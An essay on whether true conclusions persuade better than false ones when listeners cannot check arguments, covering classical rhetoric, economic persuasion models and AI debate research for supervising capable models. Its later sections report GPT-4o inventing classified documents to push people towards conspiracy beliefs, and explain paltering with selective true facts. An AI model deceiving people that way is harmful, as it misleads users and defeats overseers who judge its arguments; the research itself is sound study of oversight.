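# Whether truth stays more persuasive when listeners cannot check the arguments

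## What a persuasive advantage for truth would be

Jurors, voters, patients and others who must decide something after hearing people argue about it usually assume that a true conclusion is easier to argue for than a false one. This assumption is part of the case for adversarial trials and for free speech, and since 2018 it has been part of a proposal for supervising AI systems that reason better than their supervisors. Hardly anyone would dispute it when the listener can check the argument. A speaker who claims that a drawer is empty is more persuasive if it is, because the listener can open it. The dispute is about arguments that take more time, money or expertise to check than the listener has.

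### An old disagreement

In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that what is true and better is by nature easier to prove and more likely to persuade. He concludes that when a court or an assembly decides wrongly, the advocates on the right side are to blame. But he adds that some audiences cannot follow a demonstration, so even a speaker with exact knowledge has to persuade them by arguing from what people already accept.

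Milton has fewer reservations in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books, where he asks, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" His only condition is that nobody interferes with the contest beforehand.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias takes the opposite view. He says he has often visited the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after his brother had failed to. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it. Socrates then makes him concede that this is true only when the audience knows no medicine.

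Aristotle and Gorgias disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different things. Gorgias compares a good speaker who knows little with a poor speaker who knows a lot. Aristotle compares conclusions, and his blaming of the advocates makes sense only if both sides could have argued equally well. An orator might beat a doctor before an ignorant crowd even if, between two orators, the one with the true case usually won. At the bedside, Gorgias was using his skill to argue for the right treatment. His boast is about whether skill persuades, not whether it does more for a true conclusion than for a false one.

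In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) denies that truth always triumphs over persecution. He notes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. The advantage he grants truth works over centuries: people will generally rediscover a suppressed true opinion until one of its reappearances falls in a tolerant period. Because this advantage depends on repeated attempts, it does not establish whether a given listener will prefer the true argument to the false one on a given occasion.

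### The definition and its arithmetic

To measure that preference, hold two things fixed. One is the speakers' skill. The other is the listeners' checking ability, meaning what they can verify unaided with the time, knowledge and tools at hand. Let some speakers argue for true conclusions and others for false ones, and count how often listeners accept each. Then

persuasive advantage of truth = acceptance rate for true conclusions − acceptance rate for false conclusions.

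Suppose listeners accept 70% of true conclusions and 55% of false ones, so truth has an advantage of 15 percentage points. If training all the speakers raises those rates to 85% and 80%, the advantage shrinks to 5 points. Someone who looked only at the true conclusions would report an improvement, but listeners would be less able to use the arguments to tell true conclusions from false ones.

We can calculate a listener's accuracy from the same numbers. A listener is right when they accept a true conclusion or reject a false one, so if half of the speakers defend true conclusions, accuracy equals 50% plus half the advantage. That is 57.5% before the training and 52.5% after it. In a two-sided contest, the judge must pick one side, so the false side wins every contest the true side loses. A judge who is right 50% of the time therefore corresponds to an advantage of zero, and a judge who is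 right 60% of the time corresponds to an advantage of 20 points (60 minus 40).

A listener's accuracy is a proxy for truth's persuasive advantage only when someone other than the speaker decides which answer the speaker defends. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show why with an example in which the speaker chooses the answer and the listener believes whatever the speaker says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, choose which answer to defend on each of a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A listener who always believed it would therefore have been more than 90% accurate, but only because of the speaker's choices. That listener would have accepted correct and wrong answers alike 100% of the time, so truth would have had no persuasive advantage.

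Their own measure, the agent score difference, is closely related to the one above. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a judge gives to the true answer after hearing a speaker argue for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing a speaker argue for that. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.3 and 0.1 give about 1.10, although they are also 20 points apart. The two scales can therefore rank the same pair of experiments differently.

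### Debate, consultancy and two kinds of gap

Most of the recent evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In a debate, two speakers argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or an AI model. In a consultancy, one speaker argues alone for an answer that the experimenter has assigned, true or false, and the judge may ask questions. A house buyer who can question the seller's surveyor but cannot bring in a second one is in roughly this position. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, notes that experimenters usually assign the speaker the correct answer in exactly half of the cases. It contrasts this with "open consultancy", where the speaker chooses which answer to defend. The objection about well-behaved speakers applies to open consultancy.

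Researchers use consultancy mainly as the baseline that debate has to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think it is a weak baseline, since a win for debate may show little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That warning about comparisons seems fair, but consultancy still measures how much a true conclusion helps a speaker whom nobody contradicts.

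*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a method for supervising AI. Two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which one won. The game is zero-sum. The systems may give the same answer, although experimenters generally assign them different ones so that one system has to defend the false answer.

The speakers in such experiments have one of two kinds of advantage over the judge. With an information gap, the speakers can see facts that the judge cannot. For example, both speakers have read a short story, and the judge sees only the lines they quote. With a capability gap, the speakers reason better than the judge, although all may have the same facts, as when two chess masters dispute a position in front of a beginner looking at the same board. The capability gap is the one that matters for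 supervising very capable AI. It was hard to produce in 2018 because existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", using an information gap as a substitute.

Withholding a text from the judge is not obviously a good substitute for a gap in ability. A judge who lacks a text can settle the matter by reading a genuine quotation from it, while a beginner at chess already has every fact and still cannot see what follows from them. By 2026 experimenters could try to study the capability gap directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers. They relied instead on the difference between a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, and judges who were either weaker models or people without expertise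 in the subject. They inferred the gap between models from benchmark rankings and acknowledge the limits of that measure.

### Why a listener cannot check

Listeners may be unable to check an argument for several reasons. Sometimes it has too many steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three at a time, so the judge can check any single step but not the whole argument. Sometimes one step would be decisive, but the listener lacks the means to carry it out. A patient may understand that a large drug trial would show whether a treatment works, but be unable to run one. In the extreme case, no amount of resources would help, as when two people argue about a coin toss and nobody uncovers the coin.

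The step can also be short but too specialised, so that the listener does not know what the words mean, as with Gorgias's crowd. Sometimes the listener can still judge it. Irving and colleagues take an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Two debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who does not know what a functor is can still see that the denial is inconsistent with what both debaters have granted. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people do this reliably, and whether a speaker could slip in a sentence that only looks like logic.

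An opponent helps the judge more in some of these cases than in others. If the argument is long, an opponent who knows where the bad step is can point to it, so the judge doesn't have to check the rest. If the judge lacks the resources to check a step, pointing to it doesn't make it any easier to check. If a step requires specialised knowledge, the opponent can offer an explanation, but the judge must then choose between two rival explanations and may be no better able to check either.

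### What can pass for an advantage of truth

Listeners in an experiment may accept true conclusions more often than false ones for reasons other than their truth, most likely because the true conclusions were more plausible to begin with. If the false answers in a set of questions are silly, listeners will reject them whatever the speakers say. Plausibility can also favour the false answer. Milton remarks that truth at first sight often looks less plausible than many errors. Researchers usually control for plausibility by putting the question to judges without any arguments and seeing what the arguments add. In one setting tested by Carro and colleagues in 2026, the AI judge was already right about 85% of the time before it read any debate, so a score far above 50% afterwards would by itself have shown very little.

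Listeners' existing opinions produce a similar illusion, but they vary from person to person, while plausibility is roughly the same for everyone. Suppose 80% of an audience already hold the true view and no argument changes anyone's mind. The speaker for the true answer gets 80% acceptance and the speaker for the false one gets 20%. Truth appears to have a 60-point advantage, although neither speaker has persuaded anyone. If the audience were evenly split, each speaker would get 50% and the illusion would disappear. For this reason, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, reports results separately for judges with mainstream and sceptical views. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start out wrong, which let them count both the wrong judges whom the arguments corrected and the right judges whom the arguments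 misled.

The effect of the speaker's own belief is harder to remove. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models for their views on 145 moral and other contentious questions, then had them debate both sides. The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. These questions had no agreed correct answer, so truth cannot be the explanation. On factual questions, a capable model mostly believes the true answer, so part of any advantage measured there may come from belief. Carro and colleagues point out that a speaker who defends a false proposition is lying only if they think it is false. A debater who sincerely believed the wrong answer might argue for it as well as the opponent argues for the right one.

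The cleanest test would use questions on which the speaker is sincerely mistaken, because the answer the speaker believes is then not the true one. AI speakers raise a further problem, since developers train them to be truthful and a model may defend a falsehood weakly for that reason alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that all such experiments assume current models can imitate dishonest argument reasonably well. If the models imitate it badly, the experiments overstate the advantage of truth.

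### The claim in its modern form

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the hypothesis that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Later writers, including Carro and colleagues, usually phrase it as "harder to lie convincingly". The added word makes the meaning clearer, since anyone can tell a lie. The hypothesis is that it is hard to keep the judge believing the lie after a capable opponent has replied.

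The reason for expecting this advantage is clearest in a game that the 2018 paper describes. Two debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and Bob has to claim that it shows a dog. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he says that the dog is lying in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that there would then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about a photograph he cannot change, until he has to deny something true about a particular pixel and Alice reveals it. The paper reports that, in informal play, lying was extremely difficult against an opponent who knew how to play.

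This hypothesis adds conditions to Aristotle's opinion. The debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could make claims that the other cannot refute. The judge must be able to recognise a refutation and must prefer it to a belief held beforehand. Irving and colleagues list the human tendency to judge arguments by their conclusions among their reasons for worry. The dispute must rest on something the judge can inspect, such as the pixel. There must also be an opponent, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about a speaker who argues alone. When these conditions hold, it predicts that judges will be right more than half of the time, even when half of them began with the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues supported the hypothesis with picture games and an analogy from the theory of computation, and they said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical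 question.

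## What a rational listener can learn from interested speakers

Since the early 1980s, economists have had a theory of how much a listener can infer from a speaker who argues without an opponent. They assume that the listener knows what the speaker wants and reasons correctly about it. Such a listener may infer everything the speaker knows or nothing, depending mostly on whether the speaker can lie.

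### Silence when evidence is verifiable

Evidence is verifiable if a speaker can send it only when it is true, or if the listener can confirm it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has verifiable evidence of several facts about his product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can conceal any of these facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom showed that the salesman gains nothing by concealing faults from a buyer who reasons correctly.

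Suppose a used car has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the buyer pays according to the grade they expect. If no seller showed the certificate, the buyer would expect the average grade, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs. Knowing this, the buyer concludes that a seller who stays silent has a 1, 2 or 3, which is 2 on average. Now the seller with a 3 does better to show it. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 shows it as well. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the buyer treats every silent seller as having a 1. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer can work through all the steps before meeting any seller.

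Vague statements don't help the seller either. If he says the car "meets or exceeds" grade 3, the buyer assumes it is exactly a 3, because a seller with a 4 would have said so. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

His general proof starts from the fact that any seller can reveal everything, so no seller will accept being underestimated. A buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so if no seller is underestimated, none can be overestimated either. The buyer therefore judges every seller accurately. If the conclusion is that the car has at least a 4, this buyer accepts it from every seller for whom it is true and from no other. In the terms used above, truth has an advantage of 100 points, even though every seller wants the sale equally and there is no opponent.

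According to *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023), this works only if it is common knowledge that the speaker is perfectly informed and that the information is verifiable. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the seller might have nothing to report, the buyer's reasoning fails. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test sometimes gives no clear result. He announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one, so the buyer cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or a failed test.

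Suppose that half of all products are good and that a fifth of tests are inconclusive. Good products with a clear result make up 40% of the total, and their sellers speak. The sellers of the other 60% stay silent: 40% are bad products with a clear result, and 20% are products with an inconclusive result, half of them good. So one silent seller in six has a good product. Listeners can't tell the silent sellers apart and give each of them that same chance, so having a good product helps a seller only if he can prove it is good. If half of all tests are inconclusive, the chance rises to one in three.

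The listener may also be short of time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer is not fooled, but may learn very little. Suppose there are ten facts about a product, each favourable with probability 70% if the product is good and 40% if it is bad, and the buyer has time for two. If the salesman chooses them, he can show two favourable facts for nearly all good products and for 95% of bad ones, so a buyer who buys only when shown two favourable facts gives truth an advantage of about 5 points. If the buyer picked two facts at random, both would be favourable for 49% of good products and 16% of bad ones, an advantage of 33 points. The facts are true and verified in both cases, but in the first the buyer has no control over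 which ones to look at.

### When a second speaker helps

Courts usually hear an opponent rather than rely on a listener as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, again assuming that the information is verifiable. They found that a sophisticated listener who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition, since scepticism can be enough to get the facts from one party. Competition is not generally enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or badly informed.

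In the case that matters most for debate, where the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the listener's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. For example, a judge might take the evidence presented at face value and never wonder what is missing, when the full evidence would justify damages of £50,000. If the judge is about to award less, the claimant gains by producing the missing documents, and if the judge is about to award more, the defendant does. Any wrong figure gives one party a reason to correct it, so the judge ends up at £50,000 without having been suspicious of anyone.

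For litigation, Wikipedia's article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions of this result: both parties have the same information, both have access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them prefers the decision that a naive judge would reach with full information. The last condition can easily fail. Suppose a drug company and a chain of clinics both profit if a regulator approves a treatment. The regulator hears two informed parties, but neither wants to produce the unfavourable trial. Milgrom and Roberts found one other case in which competition can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication, when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. Outside these cases, a listener may need both competing speakers and sophisticated scepticism.

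*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies speakers for whom disclosing, concealing or falsifying information costs money. Under some conditions, when concealing or falsifying costs money, each speaker reveals more if the others do. But when disclosing costs money, each reveals less if the others reveal more, and adding a speaker can leave the listener worse off.

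### Cheap talk

Without the certificate, the used-car seller can only say that the car is a 5. This is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. If any claim made buyers pay more, every seller would make it, including those whose car is a 1. The buyer should therefore ignore what sellers say, so truth has no persuasive advantage, and even a seller with an excellent car gets no more than the average price.

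Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker's interests partly coincide with the listener's. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much. In a standard version of their model, an engineer knows how much a bridge repair should cost, and a council knows only that every figure from £0 to £1 million is equally likely. The council wants to spend the right amount, the engineer wants it to spend £100,000 more, and both dislike large misses more than small ones.

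Exact figures are useless here. If the council believed them, an engineer who thought £300,000 was right would say £400,000, the council would learn to subtract £100,000, and the engineer would learn to add £200,000. But the engineer can credibly say whether the repair is small or large. Suppose "small" means under £300,000 and "large" means anything above, and the council spends the midpoint of the range it is told, either £150,000 or £650,000. An engineer who thinks £300,000 is right would like the council to spend £400,000. That is halfway between the two midpoints, so this engineer is indifferent between saying "small" and "large". For any smaller repair the engineer prefers to say "small", and for any larger one "large", so the engineer has no reason to lie.

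The engineer can credibly use at most seven categories when the bias is £10,000, three when it is £50,000 and two when it is £100,000. At £250,000 or more there is only one, so the council learns nothing. A listener learns less as the speaker's interests move away from their own, and learns nothing well before the two are completely opposed. The interests of a speaker who wants a yes regardless of the truth are much further from the listener's than that.

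### The prosecutor

A speaker can influence listeners without lying or hiding anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), the speaker decides in advance how to gather evidence and must then report the outcome, whatever it is. Frechette (2017) classifies cheap talk as having neither verifiable messages nor commitment, disclosure as having only verifiable messages, and Bayesian persuasion as having full commitment without verifiability.

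Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without evidence the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always found the truth would get 30% convicted. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, by choosing witnesses and tests that incriminate every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this incriminates all 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Each incriminated defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half are innocent.

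The judge's beliefs are accurate. In 60 cases the judge thinks guilt is 50% likely, and half of those defendants are guilty. In the other 40 the judge is certain of innocence, and all of those defendants are innocent. The average belief in guilt over all cases is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before the investigation. This holds for any investigation, provided that the judge knows how it works. An investigation cannot raise belief in guilt in some cases without lowering it in others, so the prosecutor cannot make the judge overestimate guilt on average. But the prosecutor wants convictions, and a conviction counts the same whether the judge is 50% or 100% sure of guilt. The prosecutor therefore does best by raising the judge's belief to exactly 50% in as many cases as possible and accepting acquittal in the rest.

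This example shows that truth can have a large advantage even when the listener gains nothing from listening. The judge accepts the charge against 100% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent, so truth has an advantage of 57 points by the measure used so far. Yet the judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if he had acquitted everyone without a hearing, because the 30 wrongful convictions cancel out the 30 correct ones. The rule that accuracy is 50% plus half the advantage applies when half of the conclusions are true, and here most are false.

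A stricter judge, who convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%, would gain something. The prosecutor can then incriminate only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. Convictions fall to about 33, and nine in ten of them are correct. The prosecutor is as self-interested as before but has to supply better evidence to get any convictions.

Commitment is a strong assumption, since a real prosecutor with a disappointing test result may be tempted to hide or alter it. Verifiability can partly replace commitment. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies speakers who gather information in secret and have a limited ability to misreport it. The listener is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the speaker discovered. The speaker also benefits when claims are more verifiable, much as they would from a greater power to commit.

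### One check for two facts

Some listeners have time to check one claim but not all of them. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) give the example of an employer who wants to hire an applicant only if their average performance in two earlier jobs was good enough. The applicant knows how both jobs went, wants to be hired regardless, and can say anything. The employer has time to interview only one former employer.

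Suppose each performance is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the applicant deserves the job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Half of all applicants deserve it. If the employer ignores what applicants say, the best rule is to always check the same one of the two performances and hire if it is at least 1/2. This rule is wrong in a quarter of cases.

The employer does better by letting the applicant choose which job to check, and hiring if the number there is at least some threshold *t*. All possible applicants can be drawn as points in a square with sides of length 1, so that areas are probabilities. With a threshold between 1/2 and 1, the employer can make two kinds of mistake.

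- Wrong acceptances are applicants with one number of at least *t* but a sum below 1. For each of the two jobs they fill a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 1 − *t*, with an area of (1 − *t*)²/2. Together that makes (1 − *t*)².
- Wrong refusals are applicants with both numbers below *t* but a sum of at least 1. They fill one right-angled triangle with short sides of 2*t* − 1 and an area of (2*t* − 1)²/2.

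The probability of a mistake is therefore

(1 − *t*)² + (2*t* − 1)²/2.

The total share of mistakes has slope 6*t* − 4, so it is lowest at *t* = 2/3. There the employer wrongly accepts 1/9 of all applicants and wrongly refuses 1/18, a total of 1/6. A threshold of 1/2 would refuse nobody who deserved the job but would raise the total back to 1/4. With the threshold at 2/3, the employer hires 89% of the deserving applicants and 22% of the others. Truth's advantage, the difference between those rates, is 67 percentage points, compared with 50 for the employer who ignored what applicants said.

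No rule can reduce the chance of a mistake below 1/6. Compare three applicants with scores of (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). Only the first deserves the job. If a single check is enough to get the first one hired, then one of the others can make the same claims and pass the same check. Under any rule, the chances of a mistake across the three therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein cover half of the square with trios of this kind that do not overlap, so the overall chance of a mistake is at least a third of a half, or 1/6.

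Here the employer gains by letting the applicant choose the evidence, because the employer can ask for an exceptional score, which undeserving applicants seldom have. The buyer with time for two facts out of ten lost by letting the seller choose, since each fact was either favourable or unfavourable and nearly every seller had two favourable ones to show.

Sometimes a fact is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. If each witness gave one of ten possible accounts, with all combinations equally likely, the testimonies agree in 10% of cases. The judge does best by making the lawyer state what each witness said, then tossing a coin to decide which one to investigate. When the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them to claim a contradiction, and the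 judge catches this half the time. The judge therefore errs in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule without a coin toss.

Glazer and Rubinstein show that when a case has two aspects and the listener can check one, the best rule errs at most a third of the time, whatever the request and however likely each case is. The listener does not have to be bound to the rule, because in problems with finitely many cases, following it can still be the best choice after hearing the speaker. The guarantee on errors does not extend to cases with many aspects. If the speaker lies about one aspect out of a hundred, one random check misses the lie 99 times in 100.

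### What the listener has to know

All these listeners know what evidence could exist. The used-car buyer knows there are certificates, and the employer knows there were two jobs. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* instead starts from a patient who doesn't know which factors should matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor to name them. A patient who has never heard of a side effect can't become suspicious when the doctor doesn't mention it, so unravelling never begins. The doctor can then mislead the patient using only true statements, which is called paltering.

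Knowing how the evidence came about matters just as much. Suppose the judge believes the prosecutor's investigation incriminates only 10% of innocent defendants. The judge will then put the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty at 81%, since 30 of every 37 people incriminated would be guilty. If the judge never revises the 10% figure, the prosecutor can use an investigation that incriminates everyone. The judge will convict every defendant, believing each is 81% likely to be guilty, when only 30% are guilty. The limit on false belief therefore depends on the judge knowing the investigation's method.

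The listener also has to know the speaker's aims. When an analyst's report on a company omits last quarter's sales, the figure was probably bad if the company paid for the report and probably good if the client was betting against the company. A reader who cannot tell which can infer little from the omission. Dziuda's financial adviser may be honest or working for a commission, and the client does not know which. If honest advisers mention drawbacks, a dishonest one may benefit from mentioning a few small ones.

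An opponent can make up for much of this ignorance by producing the missing fact or revealing who pays the speaker. A listener's failure to understand the message is harder to make up for. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer knows how favourable each fact is, and the employer in Glazer and Rubinstein's example knows what a score of 0.7 means. But a patient may be able to confirm that a laboratory report is genuine without knowing whether the value on it is alarming. Any explanation of the report is then cheap talk, which the patient cannot verify.

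## One speaker arguing for true or false conclusions

A listener who followed the theory of cheap talk would ignore any claim that a stranger with a stake in the matter would make whether or not it was true. Most people instead compare what they hear with what they know, form an impression of the speaker, and often change their minds. Several research groups have tested whether such listeners are easier to convince of true conclusions than of false ones.

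### Messages written to be true

Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, tested Milton's claim in four experiments with 4,607 participants. In the first two, participants wrote and rated messages meant to persuade. In the other two, the messages were meant to attract attention. AI language models wrote some of the messages. Readers found messages more persuasive, and were more willing to share them, when the writer had set out to say something true rather than something false. Persuasion depended mainly on whether readers thought the message was true, and sharing mainly on positive emotion and social engagement. According to PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, making a message less truthful to catch attention did not make readers more willing to share it.

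The preprint, *Truth Wins*, concluded that truth wins in the marketplace of ideas, but the published version claims only "a competitive edge". Even that claim needs qualifying, because the researchers sorted messages by the writer's intent and not by whether the conclusion was true, and honest writers can be wrong while dishonest ones can mislead with true facts. Some of the false messages may also have failed because most people have little practice at lying on request. PsyPost adds that the participants were mainly Western and educated, and that the experiments did not examine repetition or the credibility of the source.

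Readers could probably check these messages to some extent, because someone who knows a little about a subject can often tell that a claim is wrong without looking anything up. People are fairly good at this with news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. Participants rated true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference by the usual standards of psychology. They were also better at recognising false news than at accepting true news, so they erred towards scepticism. Part of the difference in ratings may be due to the choice of stories, since the ones that fact-checkers debunk may be less plausible than the average lie.

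Truth's advantage nearly disappears when listeners have little besides the speaker to judge by. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos. In one they described a story from the front page of the *New York Times*, and in the other they faced a blank screen and made up a news event. They could earn $10 by convincing a viewer that the event was real. The 193 viewers each watched 20 videos, knew that half of all the videos were false, and earned money for guessing correctly. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, a 4-point advantage for truth. Half of their visits to a video lasted less than 38 seconds, which left little time to look anything up.

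The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. On average, their estimate was right for the false videos but too high for the true ones. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia warn that people who overestimate how often the truth will be believed may put too little effort into making themselves credible. Honest speakers may not bother to bring evidence, which dishonest speakers know they need.

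The same belief may keep some people honest. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let another 276 students choose which kind of video to record. When students earned $20 if a lie convinced the viewer and $10 if a true story did, 67% chose the true story. When the payments did not depend on convincing anyone, only 18% did. But this belief cannot explain all of the honesty in the first group, because by the earlier students' average expectations, a lie would have earned $10.20 (51% of $20) and a true story $6.70. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think a dislike of lying and of risk also contributed.

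### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Skill is easier to hold constant with AI speakers, because the same model can argue for a claim in one conversation and against it in the next. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Their 2,724 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination. The study included only people who rated the chance that their theory was true between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants then rated it again.

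This design avoids two of the problems that can make truth seem more persuasive than it is. Nobody began as a firm believer or sceptic, and the speaker did not choose its side. The study uses the theories as its false conclusions, although Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguing against the theory | Change in belief after arguing for it | Average accuracy of claims against / for (0–100) |
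|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent evidence | −12.1 | +13.7 | 79 / 70 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | −12.9 | +11.9 | 89 / 77 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.2 | +4.8 | 91 / 90 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o could lie, and it moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. The small differences could easily be chance. OpenAI's safeguards hardly changed the result. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o told them about supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings, they put it at 99%.

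In the first experiment, the average changes showed no advantage for truth, but large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Of these people, 16% moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while 8% of those who heard arguments for their theory moved that far towards belief. Smaller changes were more common among people who heard arguments for the theory. Counting only changes of 40 points or more would therefore show an advantage for truth of 8 percentage points. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

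Participants could not have checked much of what they heard, because GPT-4o made about 40 factual claims per conversation and the whole session, including questionnaires, lasted less than half an hour on average. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading speaker's arguments for the theory as stronger than the other speaker's arguments against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and thought the arguments for it contained more new information. This may be because everyone had picked a theory they found partly credible, so a speaker who argued against it was also contradicting them.

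A later correction more than reversed the increase in belief. After the second rating, everyone who had heard arguments for their theory learned that the AI had misled them. An AI then rebutted the specific false claims in another conversation, and participants rated the theory a third time. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending about 6 and 3 points below where it had started. But few people who correct a falsehood have such favourable conditions. The participants had just learned that the earlier speaker was lying, and the correcting AI had the full transcript. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the rebuttal from the effect of exposing the liar. The correction also came immediately, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted without it.

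In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.8 points. The instruction seems to give truth an advantage of about 6 points.

Part of this gap came from the speaker, not the listeners. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to support a theory, it did not really do so. Often it began on the assigned side, then turned against the theory as it set out accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The rest must have raised belief by about 8 points on average, roughly two thirds of the rise in the second experiment. (Costello and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 67%, but their averages imply that about 67% of the effect remained.) When they compared only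 theories that GPT-4o was willing to argue either way, truth had an advantage of 3.2 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 6. So about half of the apparent advantage arose because the speaker abandoned the false side, much as in an open consultancy, where the speaker picks the answer.

### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o could still raise belief by about 8 points even when its claims were, on average, as accurate as those it made when arguing the other side. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which a speaker may stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false one.

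Suppose someone wants to suggest that a warehouse owner burned down his own building. They can truthfully say that he raised his insurance in the spring, that the night guard was away when the fire started, and that the fire brigade refused to discuss the cause. They leave out that he raises his insurance every spring, that the guard has every Sunday off, and that the brigade never comments during an investigation. A listener could check each statement, find nothing false, and come away more convinced than before. The listener needs the missing context, but nothing in the statements reveals that any is missing.

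Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, directly compared paltering with lying. They had AI models write news articles that were favourable or unfavourable to their subject, and assigned the articles to readers at random. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream coverage, some exaggerated, and some contained fabrications. The fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts. This suggests that a writer with a slant loses little persuasive power by sticking to the facts. It does not show that truth and falsehood are equally persuasive, since an unfavourable article can be fair.

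GPT-4o lost more than that when it had to be accurate, probably because of the subject. Mainstream coverage contains plenty of good and bad news about most people and institutions, so a writer can find enough true material for either slant. Fewer facts suggest that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals from aircraft. Paltering relies on facts that look bad out of context, and there are more of these for some false conclusions than for others.

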